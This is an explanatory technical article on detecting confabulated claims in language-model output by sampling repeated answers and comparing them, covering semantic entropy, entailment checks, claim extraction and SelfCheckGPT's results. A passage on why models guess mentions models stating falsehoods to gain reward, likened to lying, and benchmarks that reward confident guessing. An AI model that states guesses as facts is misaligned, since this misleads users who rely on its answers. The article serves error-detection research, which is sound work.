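# Detecting Confabulated Sentences and Claims by Comparing Repeated Answers

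## What confabulations are and why repeated answers can reveal them

Large language models are programs that generate text, and their false statements usually read as fluently as their true ones. A model asked for a little-known scientist's birthday will often give a definite date, with no sign in the wording if it is wrong. Readers can check each statement against an outside source, but that takes time, and for some statements no source exists. One family of detection methods instead gives the same model the same prompt several times and compares the answers. If the birthday changes from answer to answer, at most one of the dates can be true.

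The original answer is the text whose statements are in doubt. The repeated answers are further answers drawn at random from the same model to the same prompt. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts in May 2025 produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

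### How a model draws an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026). The softmax formula, given in *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), turns the scores into probabilities: a token with score z gets probability exp(z/T), divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens. A routine called the decoder then picks one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The cycle repeats with the longer text until the answer ends.

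The T in the formula is the temperature, which the user or the provider sets. If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the first a probability of 0.67 and the last 0.09. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 0.87 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 changes them to 0.51 and 0.19. A higher temperature therefore gives unlikely tokens a greater chance of being drawn. As the temperature approaches zero, random drawing turns into always taking the most likely token, according to *Large Language Models* (2026).

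One different token early in an answer can change everything after it. Once the text reads "born in March", the model scores each possible next token as a continuation of those words. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different sequences of only 20 tokens, so two long answers to the same prompt will almost never match word for word. Most of that variation is in phrasing, so a useful method has to compare the answers' meanings.

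The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator. With the same starting value (the seed), prompt and computing conditions, the model produces the same answer again. Commercial services rarely offer such conditions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that these services' answers can vary even at temperature zero. Hydari and Iqbal list possible causes, including how a provider groups requests for processing and small numerical differences in the computation.

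### Hallucination and confabulation

"Hallucination" is a broad term for false or unsupported content in a model's output. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines it as plausible but false statements. Older definitions also include text that departs from a source document the model was given. The term covers errors from any cause, which complicates building a detector because a method that catches one kind of error may be useless against another.

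In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) defined confabulations as a narrower class of hallucinations, claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". By arbitrary they mean that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a question about the target of Sotorasib, a cancer drug that acts on a mutated form of the protein KRAS. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutation, so a user who got the correct answer got it by chance.

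Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulation from three other mechanisms with similar symptoms. A model may be consistently wrong because its training data contained an error, such as a common misconception. It may produce a falsehood in pursuit of a reward, which they compare to lying. Or it may fail systematically at reasoning or at applying what it learned to new cases. They want each mechanism treated separately, and they say explicitly that their method does not help when a model's output is systematically bad. A false claim that appears in most or all of a model's answers is a consistent error, whichever of these mechanisms caused it.

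The classes are less distinct than the list suggests. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3, although the correct count is 1. The cause was a weakness in processing text rather than a missing fact, since DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got the count right. The error still fits the definition of a confabulation because it varied between trials. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from 2026, includes the cause in the definition and uses the term for cases where a model answers without sufficient knowledge. The behavioural definition is more practical for detection because repeated answers show the variation directly, while its cause has to be inferred.

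### Why models guess

A model could reply "I don't know" instead of inventing a date. Kalai and colleagues explain the invention by the two stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Large models make few mistakes with features of that text that follow rules, such as spelling. But birthdays can't be predicted from a person's name or career. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares writing with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can do the sorting by accepting every statement above a certain probability. The paper proves that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice its error rate when sorting a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors. A model that can't tell valid statements from invalid ones will therefore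 write falsehoods, even if its training text contained none.

For facts without a pattern, they derive a more concrete limit, which extends an earlier result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). After pretraining, the model's error rate on these facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should give false birthdays in at least about 20% of cases. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who found that the share of items occurring only once in a random sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. The share of facts seen once therefore indicates how many facts the model never saw.

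The exact theorem subtracts three corrections from that share. The first is 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers, which for birthdays is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The second shrinks as the training data grow and falls below 0.015 at a hundred million examples. The third measures miscalibration, roughly a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text. This correction is usually small after pretraining, but the theorem does not make hallucination inevitable, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors and would be badly calibrated in this sense.

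This account also gives a reason to expect the errors to vary. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, and when the training text gives little reason to prefer one of them, the model spreads probability over many dates, so repeated samples give different dates. Kalai and colleagues list falsehoods repeated in the training text as a separate cause of error. In that case, the model has learned one particular wrong answer and may give it every time.

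The second stage, post-training, is supposed to turn the imitator into a reliable assistant. Here the authors blame the tests. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit at all for "I don't know". OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

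| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

When only right answers count, o4-mini scores higher than the other model despite making almost three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing improves a model's expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. *Nature* has since published the argument in an article titled *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, according to a Georgia Tech announcement with the same title.

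### What follows from disagreement, and what from agreement

Suppose ten answers to one question give four different birthdays for the same person, with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A person has only one birthday, so an answer picked at random from the ten is right with a probability of at most 0.4. If the true date is the one with a share of 0.3, the probability is 0.3, and if no answer contains the true date, it is zero. This holds for any model, however it was trained, as long as the answers exclude one another. "Born in France" and "born in Paris" do not, because both can be true.

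The limit applies to a random draw. A date's share is not the probability that the date is true, and the date with a share of 0.1 may well be the right one. Whether common answers are right more often than rare ones has to be tested. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) named this assumption and proposed statistical tests for it. In the version they find most useful, a correct answer resembles the other answers to the same question more than an incorrect one does. They tested it on eight datasets for question answering, summarisation and translating questions into database queries, and found it widespread, though its strength differed between datasets.

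When two sentences contradict each other, at least one must be false, but the actual error rate can be well above that minimum. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) had models write two alternative sentences for the same place in a text and looked for pairs that contradicted each other. Both sentences were false in 63.1% of the contradictory pairs from ChatGPT, so a sentence taken at random from these pairs was true only about 18% of the time, compared with a logical maximum of 50%. The method also flagged claims that a search could not settle. For 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions, the researchers found no text online that would verify or refute them.

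Now suppose that all ten answers give the same birthday. The largest share is 1, so the upper limit on the probability of being right is also 1, which rules nothing out. The ten answers may all be right or all be wrong. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 returned the same incorrect response to repeated queries. When answers are incompatible, at least some of them must be false. But to infer from agreement that the answers are true, one needs an assumption about how the model errs.

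In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) work out what that assumption would have to be. Agreement measures how concentrated a model's answers are, regardless of which answer is correct. But suppose the most common wrong answer never accounts for more than a fraction 1/L of the total probability of being wrong. Then no wrong answer can have a probability above 1/L, so any answer that does must be right. If L is 2, an answer given more than half the time must be right, but if L is 1, even a unanimous answer may be wrong because all the errors can fall on a single answer.

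Nobody can compute L for a new question without already knowing the answer. Khanbayov and Kurban measured it for three chart-reading models, using charts with known answers. They redrew each chart in eight styles to get eight answers per question. Among questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model. That corresponds to a threshold of about 0.67 to 0.75, but half of these questions had an L at or below the median, so a safe threshold would have to be higher still. These figures may not hold for birthdays or biographies, but they show that wrong answers can cluster heavily on one alternative. How strongly agreement supports an answer also depends on the question. Ten blind guesses at a date would almost never all match, whereas two blind guesses at a yes-or-no question match half the time.

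### From answers to claims

Most answers contain many claims, a claim being the smallest statement that can be true or false by itself. One example from Mündler and colleagues is a sentence saying that the computer-vision researcher William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States. It contains two claims, one about the date and one about the country. When ChatGPT wrote an alternative sentence, it gave his birth year as 1960. The new sentence conflicts with the claim about the date but not the one about the country, so a detector that judged only whole sentences would cast doubt on the country as well.

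Programs usually compare the meanings of claims by testing for entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "He was born on August 15, 1955" entails "He was born in 1955", but the reverse does not hold. "He was born in 1960" contradicts both, and "He was born in the United States" is neutral towards them. Two texts have the same meaning if they entail each other, as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" do. Entailment can also depend on context. The word "Paris" entails those sentences only when it answers a question about the French capital.

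Natural language inference (NLI) models automate this test. Given "He was born in 1960" and "He was born in 1955", the model should return "contradiction". Farquhar and colleagues tried both a small model trained for the purpose and general chat models prompted to choose between entailment, contradiction and neutral. They settled on GPT-3.5, whose labels agreed well with those of human raters. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) describes the simplest use of these labels, checking one claim against each repeated answer and taking the share of answers that support it. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues use, instead groups answers by meaning using entailment and then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

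Both can work as black-box methods, which need only the text a model returns. Anyone with access to a commercial chat service can send it the same prompt ten times and compare the answers. White-box methods, as Xiao and colleagues classify them, also need token probabilities, internal states or weights, which providers often withhold.

Detectors are commonly measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random false claim as more suspect than a random true one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy on short answers from 2023 models, so in about 79 of 100 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong one had the higher entropy. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

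## Drawing the repeated answers and splitting the text into claims

To score a text, a detector needs a set of repeated answers and a list of statements to check against them. A confabulated claim can look well supported if the answers are too few or too alike. The statements also need to be short enough that a true claim and a false one don't share a score.

### Sampling settings

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages. They generated each original answer at temperature 0 and drew 20 repeated answers at temperature 1. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, did much the same with one-sentence answers, generating the answer under test at temperature 0.1 and ten repeated answers at temperature 1. Each repeated answer should come from a fresh conversation, because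 a model that can see its earlier answer may copy it.

When the sampling temperature is near zero, the repeated answers are almost identical, so a wrong birthday recurs as consistently as a right one. But at very high temperatures, the model makes mistakes about facts it usually gets right, so fewer of the repeated answers support true claims.

Many systems also use nucleus sampling, or top-p, which removes the least likely tokens before each draw. The decoder ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With p set to 0.9, the first two add up to 0.91, so the decoder drops the third and draws the others with probabilities of 0.74 and 0.26. This prevents the occasional nonsensical word, but it can also remove a rare alternative that would have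 revealed the model's uncertainty.

### How many answers

A claim's support score is the share of repeated answers that entail it. With N answers and a yes-or-no verdict on each, the score has only N + 1 possible values, so five answers allow 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Some detectors average an NLI model's probabilities instead of counting verdicts. This gives finer values, but the score still depends on which answers the language model happened to produce.

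If a share s of the answers the model might give support a claim, the support score from N answers has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/N). The error is largest at s = 0.5, where it is about 0.22 for 5 answers, 0.16 for 10 and 0.11 for 20. Halving the error takes four times as many answers.

Suppose two claims from different texts have true shares of 0.7 and 0.5. With five repeated answers each, the second claim ranks above the first about 16% of the time, and the two tie about 20% of the time. With 20 answers each, the second ranks above the first about 7% of the time, and they tie under 6% of the time.

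The gains from drawing more repeated answers level off early. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) asked five models for 500 biographies and for facts about 400 other topics, such as chemical elements and mountains. They drew ten repeated answers to each prompt, then recalculated the detectors' accuracy with fewer. When they compared claims directly with the repeated answers, using three answers instead of one raised AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07. Answers beyond the fifth usually added less than 0.01. They conclude that five are typically enough.

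A likely reason is that many true and false claims appear in such different shares of the answers that five answers are enough to separate them, while others appear equally often, so drawing more answers doesn't help. For example, a false claim that the model makes every time appears in 100% of the answers, whether there are five or 100.

Flagging claims with a fixed cut-off requires more precise support scores than ranking them does. Suppose a user flags every claim with a support score below 0.6. A claim with a true share of 0.8 would be flagged by chance about 6% of the time with five answers and about 1% with 20.

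### Why entropy comes out too low

Support scores and semantic entropy are both noisy when computed from a small sample, but semantic entropy is also too low on average, while the support score is right on average. Semantic entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the groups of answers with the same meaning, where p is a group's share of the answers. It is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more meanings.

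The usual black-box version, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced, puts the observed shares into this formula. Statisticians call the result the plugin estimate. Suppose a model spreads its answers evenly over ten birthdays, so that the true entropy is ln 10, or 2.30. Ten answers will contain only six or seven of those dates on average, and the plugin estimate will average about 1.77. If the model guesses evenly among all 365 days, the true entropy is 5.90, but the estimate from ten answers can't exceed 2.30.

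The estimate leaves out the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the meanings that did not appear in the sample. McCabe and Huang (2026) explain in *SENECA* that the classic way to estimate this mass is to divide the number of meanings seen exactly once by the number of answers. Kalai and colleagues applied the same idea, which came from Turing, to facts in training data.

Suppose ten answers fall into five groups, with five answers in one, two in another and one in each of the other three. Three meanings occur once, so the estimated missing mass is 0.3, and the observed meanings cover the remaining 0.7. Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen published a correction in 2003 for measuring species diversity. It multiplies each observed share by the coverage, here 0.7, then divides each group's term in the entropy sum by the chance that a group of that size would appear at least once in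 ten draws. Rare groups are easy to miss, so this division increases their terms the most, which compensates for similar groups that the sample missed. Here, the correction raises the entropy from 1.36 to 1.81.

McCabe and colleagues measured the problem on five models with up to 12 billion parameters. They compared entropy estimates from ten answers with the entropy of 100 answers, which they treated as the true value. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the plugin estimate's mean squared error ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 across the models. Their correction reduced it to between 0.69 and 0.83. The correction adapts Chao and Shen's formula, which fails when all ten answers differ and sets the missing mass to zero when no meaning occurs exactly once. To cover these cases, they also estimate the number of meanings from an NLI model's entailment probabilities for pairs of answers, and generally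 use the larger of the two estimates.

The correction can overestimate the entropy. For three questions put to Gemma 3, an open model from Google, a very rare second meaning happened to appear among the first ten answers, and the corrected entropy was far too high. Grouping mistakes can have the same effect. If the NLI model classifies two equivalent phrasings as different, one meaning is counted as two.

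McCabe and Huang's newer estimator, SENECA, starts from an assumed missing mass and works out how probable each meaning would then be. From those probabilities it calculates the missing mass expected in a sample of that size, and it adjusts the assumption until the assumed and expected values match. In simulations with ten draws from 72 distributions, SENECA had the lowest average error whenever there were more categories than draws.

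Better entropy estimates improve error detection only modestly. Correcting the bias helps because it is worst for the most scattered answers, whereas an equal bias in every score would leave AUROC unchanged. In McCabe and colleagues' tests on short answers, their corrected entropy ranked above the standard versions, including one that uses token probabilities, but estimating the number of distinct meanings did as well or better. A variant of SENECA came third among the methods McCabe and Huang compared for detecting incorrect answers. A correction can also do little when the sample shows no variation. If all ten answers mean the same, the plugin entropy and Chao and Shen's estimate are both zero.

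### Whether training makes the answers more alike

How often this happens depends partly on post-training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released the versions from each stage of training. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The finished reasoning model kept 38% of the diversity of the base model, the version before post-training, and the finished model that answers directly kept 34%. A version that went straight to reinforcement learning without the usual stages kept 93%.

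Most of the reasoning model's loss came when it learned to imitate example answers written by two other models. The direct-answer model learned from more varied sources and lost less at that stage but more later. Karouzos and colleagues therefore think the training data matter as well as the method.

Some of this loss is harmless, because a model's answers also become less varied when it stops making scattered mistakes. On a coding test, only 38% of the lost diversity remained when the researchers looked at correct answers alone, so most of the loss came from errors disappearing. On a test of following instructions, the figure was 83%. Detecting confabulations depends on whether the remaining wrong answers still differ from one another.

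*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measures how often ten answers to a question all fall into one group. When they do, methods that rely on disagreement give every answer the same score and so perform at chance. On TruthfulQA, a question set that includes many common misconceptions, this happened on 1.0% of 200 questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the post-trained version. The rate was much lower for other post-trained models, at 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B. In a separate series of models, most of the increase came with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

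These percentages depend heavily on how one decides that two answers match. Liu's main measure compares spelling by the share of two-character sequences the answers have in common. It put all ten answers in one group for 40% of the full set of 790 questions, while a measure based on meaning did so for 79%. A fixed threshold on either measure can miss a difference that matters, such as a different year in an otherwise identical sentence.

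Changing the sampling settings recovers only part of the variation. In a small test of 50 questions with five answers each, Liu found that all five answers agreed on 62% of questions at a temperature of 0.3 and still on 38% at 1.5. Drawing ten answers instead of three reduced the rate of complete agreement from 46% to 40%. The effect of longer answers is unclear because Liu's results conflict. In one test of 50 questions, the rate fell from 32% to 8% as answers grew from 40 to 200 tokens, but in another test of 200 questions, it was 33.5% at 200 tokens.

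*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Lake and colleagues that post-training makes answers more alike but puts more perspectives into each one. If this holds for long answers, and several answers each make most of the same points, a true claim is less likely to lose support just because an answer left it out.

### What reasoning before answering does

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of this reasoning by running two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off while keeping everything else the same, including each model's weights. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode, across five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

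Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem agree. For example, if six of the eight answers are wrong, and four of those give the same value while the other two are unique, 12 of the 30 ordered pairs match, so the collision rate is 0.4. With reasoning on, this rate rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one.

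The rate still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data when Althoubi included only problems that a model got wrong at least twice in both modes. This restriction matters because reasoning also made both models more accurate, so the problems they still got wrong might have been ones with a tempting wrong answer. Reasoning therefore makes errors harder to detect by comparing repeated answers, but the improvement in accuracy offsets part of this harm. Averaged over the comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%.

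One of the Olmo results fits Althoubi's. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed their models' reasoning, they used an NLI-based measure and found more logical conflict between answers in two sets of maths problems, which they attribute to more varied wrong answers. The overall diversity of final answers barely changed, so they conclude that training had already determined it. This seems to disagree with Althoubi's result, but the diversity measure includes correct answers, while Althoubi's covers only wrong ones.

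Neither experiment tested claims in long texts. The closest evidence comes from Bouchard and colleagues, who counted the different claims across all the repeated answers and divided by the number of claims in the original answer. For biographies, the ratio was 2.62 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons by default, and 3.21 for GPT-4o mini, which does not. The detectors worked about equally well on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash also reasons by default, but its ratio was 3.03, and these models differ in many ways besides reasoning. So concentrated errors have been shown to be a problem for questions with a single answer, and are plausibly a problem for biographies.

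### Splitting the original answer

Splitting a text into sentences is easy. Bouchard and colleagues did it with spaCy, a standard software package, without further calls to a language model. But the sentences in the biographies they studied contained between four and five claims on average.

Min, Krishna and colleagues popularised a finer division with *FActScore* (2023), which breaks a long answer into short "atomic" facts and grades each one. A language model does the splitting. Bouchard and colleagues instructed theirs to put one independent fact on each line, normally as a subject, a verb and an object, and to replace pronouns with the original subject. One example in the instructions splits a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims. The first five cover his date of birth, retirement, nationality, and work as an astronaut and as a test pilot. The last three describe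 his role in increasing detail: he piloted the command module, he did so for Apollo 11, and he did so for Apollo 11 in 1969.

Splitting the text could introduce errors, so two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. All but one matched the original text, and only three claims were missing. The sample was small and covered only one extraction model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on well-organised factual prose. Arguments, instructions or text full of conditions might be harder to split.

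Splitting the text more finely also takes more computation. With ten repeated answers, the researchers needed about 50 comparisons per answer for sentences and about 250 for claims, plus one call to a language model to extract the claims.

Some researchers use units smaller than a claim. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) labels errors on individual entities, such as names and dates. In "William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States", a detector could then mark only the date. But an entity is neither true nor false by itself. "1955" is wrong only as the year of Freeman's birth, and an answer that mentions 1955 for another reason doesn't support it. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) keeps the date connected to the birth by turning a text into triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Freeman; born on; August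 15, 1955). Triples are easy for a program to compare, but they suit simple facts best. A statement such as "Collins piloted the command module on Apollo 11 in 1969" has too many parts for one triple, so some have to be split off or dropped.

### Pronouns, opinions and overlapping claims

A claim has to make sense without its original sentence. "He won the prize in 1998" doesn't identify the person or the prize, so if a repeated answer mentions someone else who won a prize that year, the program comparing the two may count it as support. Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims and found that 13 (3.2%) still needed context, even though the instructions had forbidden pronouns as subjects.

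Subjective statements raise a different problem. The extraction instructions give "Emory University has a strong athletics program" as an example of a correct answer, but reasonable people could disagree about "strong", and no reference text can settle it. Repeated answers could still agree on the statement, but the resulting high support score wouldn't show whether it is true. Bouchard and colleagues had a language model label every claim objective or subjective and left the subjective ones out of their evaluation. A detector in use would also have to filter these claims out or show them without a score.

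The last three claims about Collins depend on one another. If he was the pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, he was also the pilot for Apollo 11, and a pilot. One mistake about the mission would make two of these claims false and so count as two errors. But the overlap can also help show which detail is in doubt. An answer that supports a longer claim also supports the shorter ones it contains, so the shorter claims should score at least as high. If "pilot for Apollo 11" scored 0.9 and "pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969" scored 0.4, the doubt would be about the year.

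The claims in an answer are also dependent, regardless of their wording, because they are all checked against the same repeated answers. If one of those answers is short or off topic, it lowers every claim's score, so 20 claims checked against five answers are not 20 independent tests.

### Why sentences are harder

A sentence is fully correct only if every claim in it is. Bouchard and colleagues graded claims and sentences from the same biographies against Wikipedia, and a much smaller share of the sentences were correct. If the claims in a sentence were right or wrong independently of one another, the probability that a sentence with k claims is correct would be the share of correct claims raised to the power k. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72.3% of the claims and 46.2% of the sentences were correct, which implies a k of about 2.4, since 0.723 to the power 2.4 is about 0.46. The next-to-last column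 of the table gives this value of k for each model, and the last column gives the number of claims extracted per sentence.

| Model | Claims correct | Sentences correct | Independent claims that would explain the gap | Claims extracted per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 46.2% | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 45.5% | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.7% | 34.7% | 2.4 | 4.5 |
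| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 53.2% | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68.6% | 41.1% | 2.4 | 4.0 |

For every model, the real number of claims per sentence is much higher than the number implied by assuming that claims are true or false independently. If Gemini 2.5 Flash's 4.9 claims per sentence were independent, only about 20% of its sentences would have been correct. Overlapping claims, like those about Collins, explain part of the difference because they are true or false together. Errors may also cluster, for instance when a model describes the wrong person and gets the job, employer and dates wrong in one sentence. The comparison is inexact because the claim figures exclude subjective claims, while the sentence figures include every sentence.

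Long sentences are also harder to score. Suppose all five claims in a sentence are true and each appears in 80% of the repeated answers. If the claims appear independently of each other, about 33% of the answers will contain all five and so entail the whole sentence. The true sentence would then get a support score of 0.33, which is hard to tell apart from the score of a sentence with one invented detail.

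The correct label is also less certain for a sentence than for a claim. When Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade samples that Gemini 2.5 Flash had already graded, the two models' grades matched on 89% to 92% of the claims but only 82% to 85% of the sentences. Manakul and colleagues had people label 1,908 sentences and needed a middle category for the 33% that were on topic but partly wrong. For their main test, they counted these as false, along with the 40% that were entirely invented.

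Treating partly wrong sentences as false also throws away correct information. Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies averaged 4.9 claims per sentence, and 27.7% of the claims were wrong. If all those errors fell in the 53.8% of sentences graded as incorrect, those sentences averaged about 2.5 false claims and 2.4 true ones. A program that deleted every incorrect sentence would then remove almost as many true claims as false ones.

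## Scoring a sentence or claim by its support in the repeated answers

Manakul and colleagues introduced the approach that most later methods use to score a sentence or claim. Their method, SelfCheckGPT, compares each sentence of the original answer with every repeated answer and averages the results into an inconsistency score for that sentence. A score near 0 means that the repeated answers agree with the sentence, and a score near 1 means that they don't. The researchers tried five ways of making the comparison, which differ most when a repeated answer leaves out a detail.

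Suppose the original answer contains the sentence "She was born in Leeds in 1931 and trained as a chemist", and five repeated answers give these details:

| Repeated answer | Birthplace | Birth year | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leeds | 1931 | chemist |
| 2 | Leeds | 1934 | chemist |
| 3 | Leeds | none given | chemist |
| 4 | Bradford | 1929 | chemist |
| 5 | none given | none given | chemist |

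All five answers support the claim that she trained as a chemist, three support Leeds and only one supports 1931. Of the other four, two give a different year and two give none. A detector that counts only contradictions gives the year an inconsistency score of 2/5, or 0.4. One that counts every answer that doesn't support the year gives it 4/5, or 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the second detector would flag the year.

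### The five comparisons in SelfCheckGPT

**BERTScore** measures how similar two sentences are. It turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers that depends on the word's context) and pairs up the closest vectors. For each repeated answer, Manakul and colleagues find the sentence most similar to the one under test. They average these similarities over the answers and subtract the result from 1. This method can miss contradictions, because sentences like "She was born in 1931" and "She was born in 1934" differ by only one word and so are scored as very similar.

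**Question answering** compares specific details. One program writes four-option multiple-choice questions about the sentence, such as one about the year of birth. Another program answers each question after reading the original answer, and again after reading each repeated answer. The simplest score is the share of repeated answers that lead it to pick a different option than the original answer did.

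The program has to pick an option even when a repeated answer gives no year, so the researchers used another model to estimate how likely the text is to answer the question, and weighted each match or mismatch by that probability. They applied Bayes' rule, assuming that true and false sentences are equally common and that the options match 80% of the time for a true sentence and 20% for a false one. With M matches and D mismatches, the score is 4^D / (4^M + 4^D). For 1931 there is one match and two mismatches, and the two answers without a year ideally get no weight, so the score is 16/(4 + 16), or 0.8.

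**Word counts** take the least computation. The researchers count how often each word occurs in the repeated answers and the original combined, and score a sentence by its rarest word. In the example, "1931" occurs twice and "chemist" six times. The score is −log p, where p is the word's share of all the words, so it has no upper limit, unlike the other four scores. They also tried sequences of up to five words, but single words detected false sentences best. The count ignores what a word refers to, so if another answer said that her school burned down in 1931, the year would look better supported.

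**The NLI version** gives an NLI model a repeated answer followed by the sentence under test. The model produces a raw score for each of its three classes. If z_e is the raw score for entailment and z_c the one for contradiction, the probability of contradiction is

P(contradict) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)).

The inconsistency score is the average of this probability over the N repeated answers. The formula does not use the raw score for neutral.

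**The prompt version** shows a chat model a repeated answer and then the sentence, and asks, "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5. If x_n is the value for the nth repeated answer, the inconsistency score is

(x_1 + x_2 + … + x_N) / N.

An answer that gives no birth year doesn't support 1931, so a model that takes the question literally will reply no. The prompt version should therefore give the year a score of 0.8.

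The prompt version is also the most expensive, because it needs a separate reply to check each sentence against each repeated answer. Checking 1,908 sentences against 20 answers each took 38,160 replies. Manakul and colleagues estimated that these would cost about $20 with ChatGPT and $200 with GPT-3 at the prices of the time. In the researchers' first trials, smaller models, including LLaMA and an earlier version of GPT-3, failed at the task.

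### The experiment on GPT-3's biographies

The researchers tested the five comparisons on the 238 passages GPT-3 wrote about people in WikiBio, a collection of the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies. To avoid very obscure people, they chose at random from the longest fifth of the articles. Of the 1,908 labelled sentences, 761 were major errors (entirely invented), 631 were minor errors (partly wrong) and 516 were accurate, so 73% were non-factual.

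Two people labelled 201 of the sentences. Their agreement on the three labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.595. It rose to 0.748 when the researchers merged major and minor errors, so the annotators disagreed more about how bad an error was than about whether there was one. When two annotators disagreed, the researchers kept the worse label.

They measured accuracy by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the detector flags. Lowering the cut-off usually raises recall but lowers precision, and AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A detector that ranks sentences at random gets an AUPRC equal to the share of all sentences that are false, which here was 73.0 on a scale of 0 to 100.

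| Method | Non-factual sentences | Major errors, excluding wholly invented passages | Accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, average | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, least likely token | 87.5 | 35.9 | 50.5 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 46.0 | 44.2 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 40.1 | 48.1 |
| Word counts, rarest word | 85.6 | 41.0 | 58.5 |
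| NLI | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 |
| Prompt | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 |

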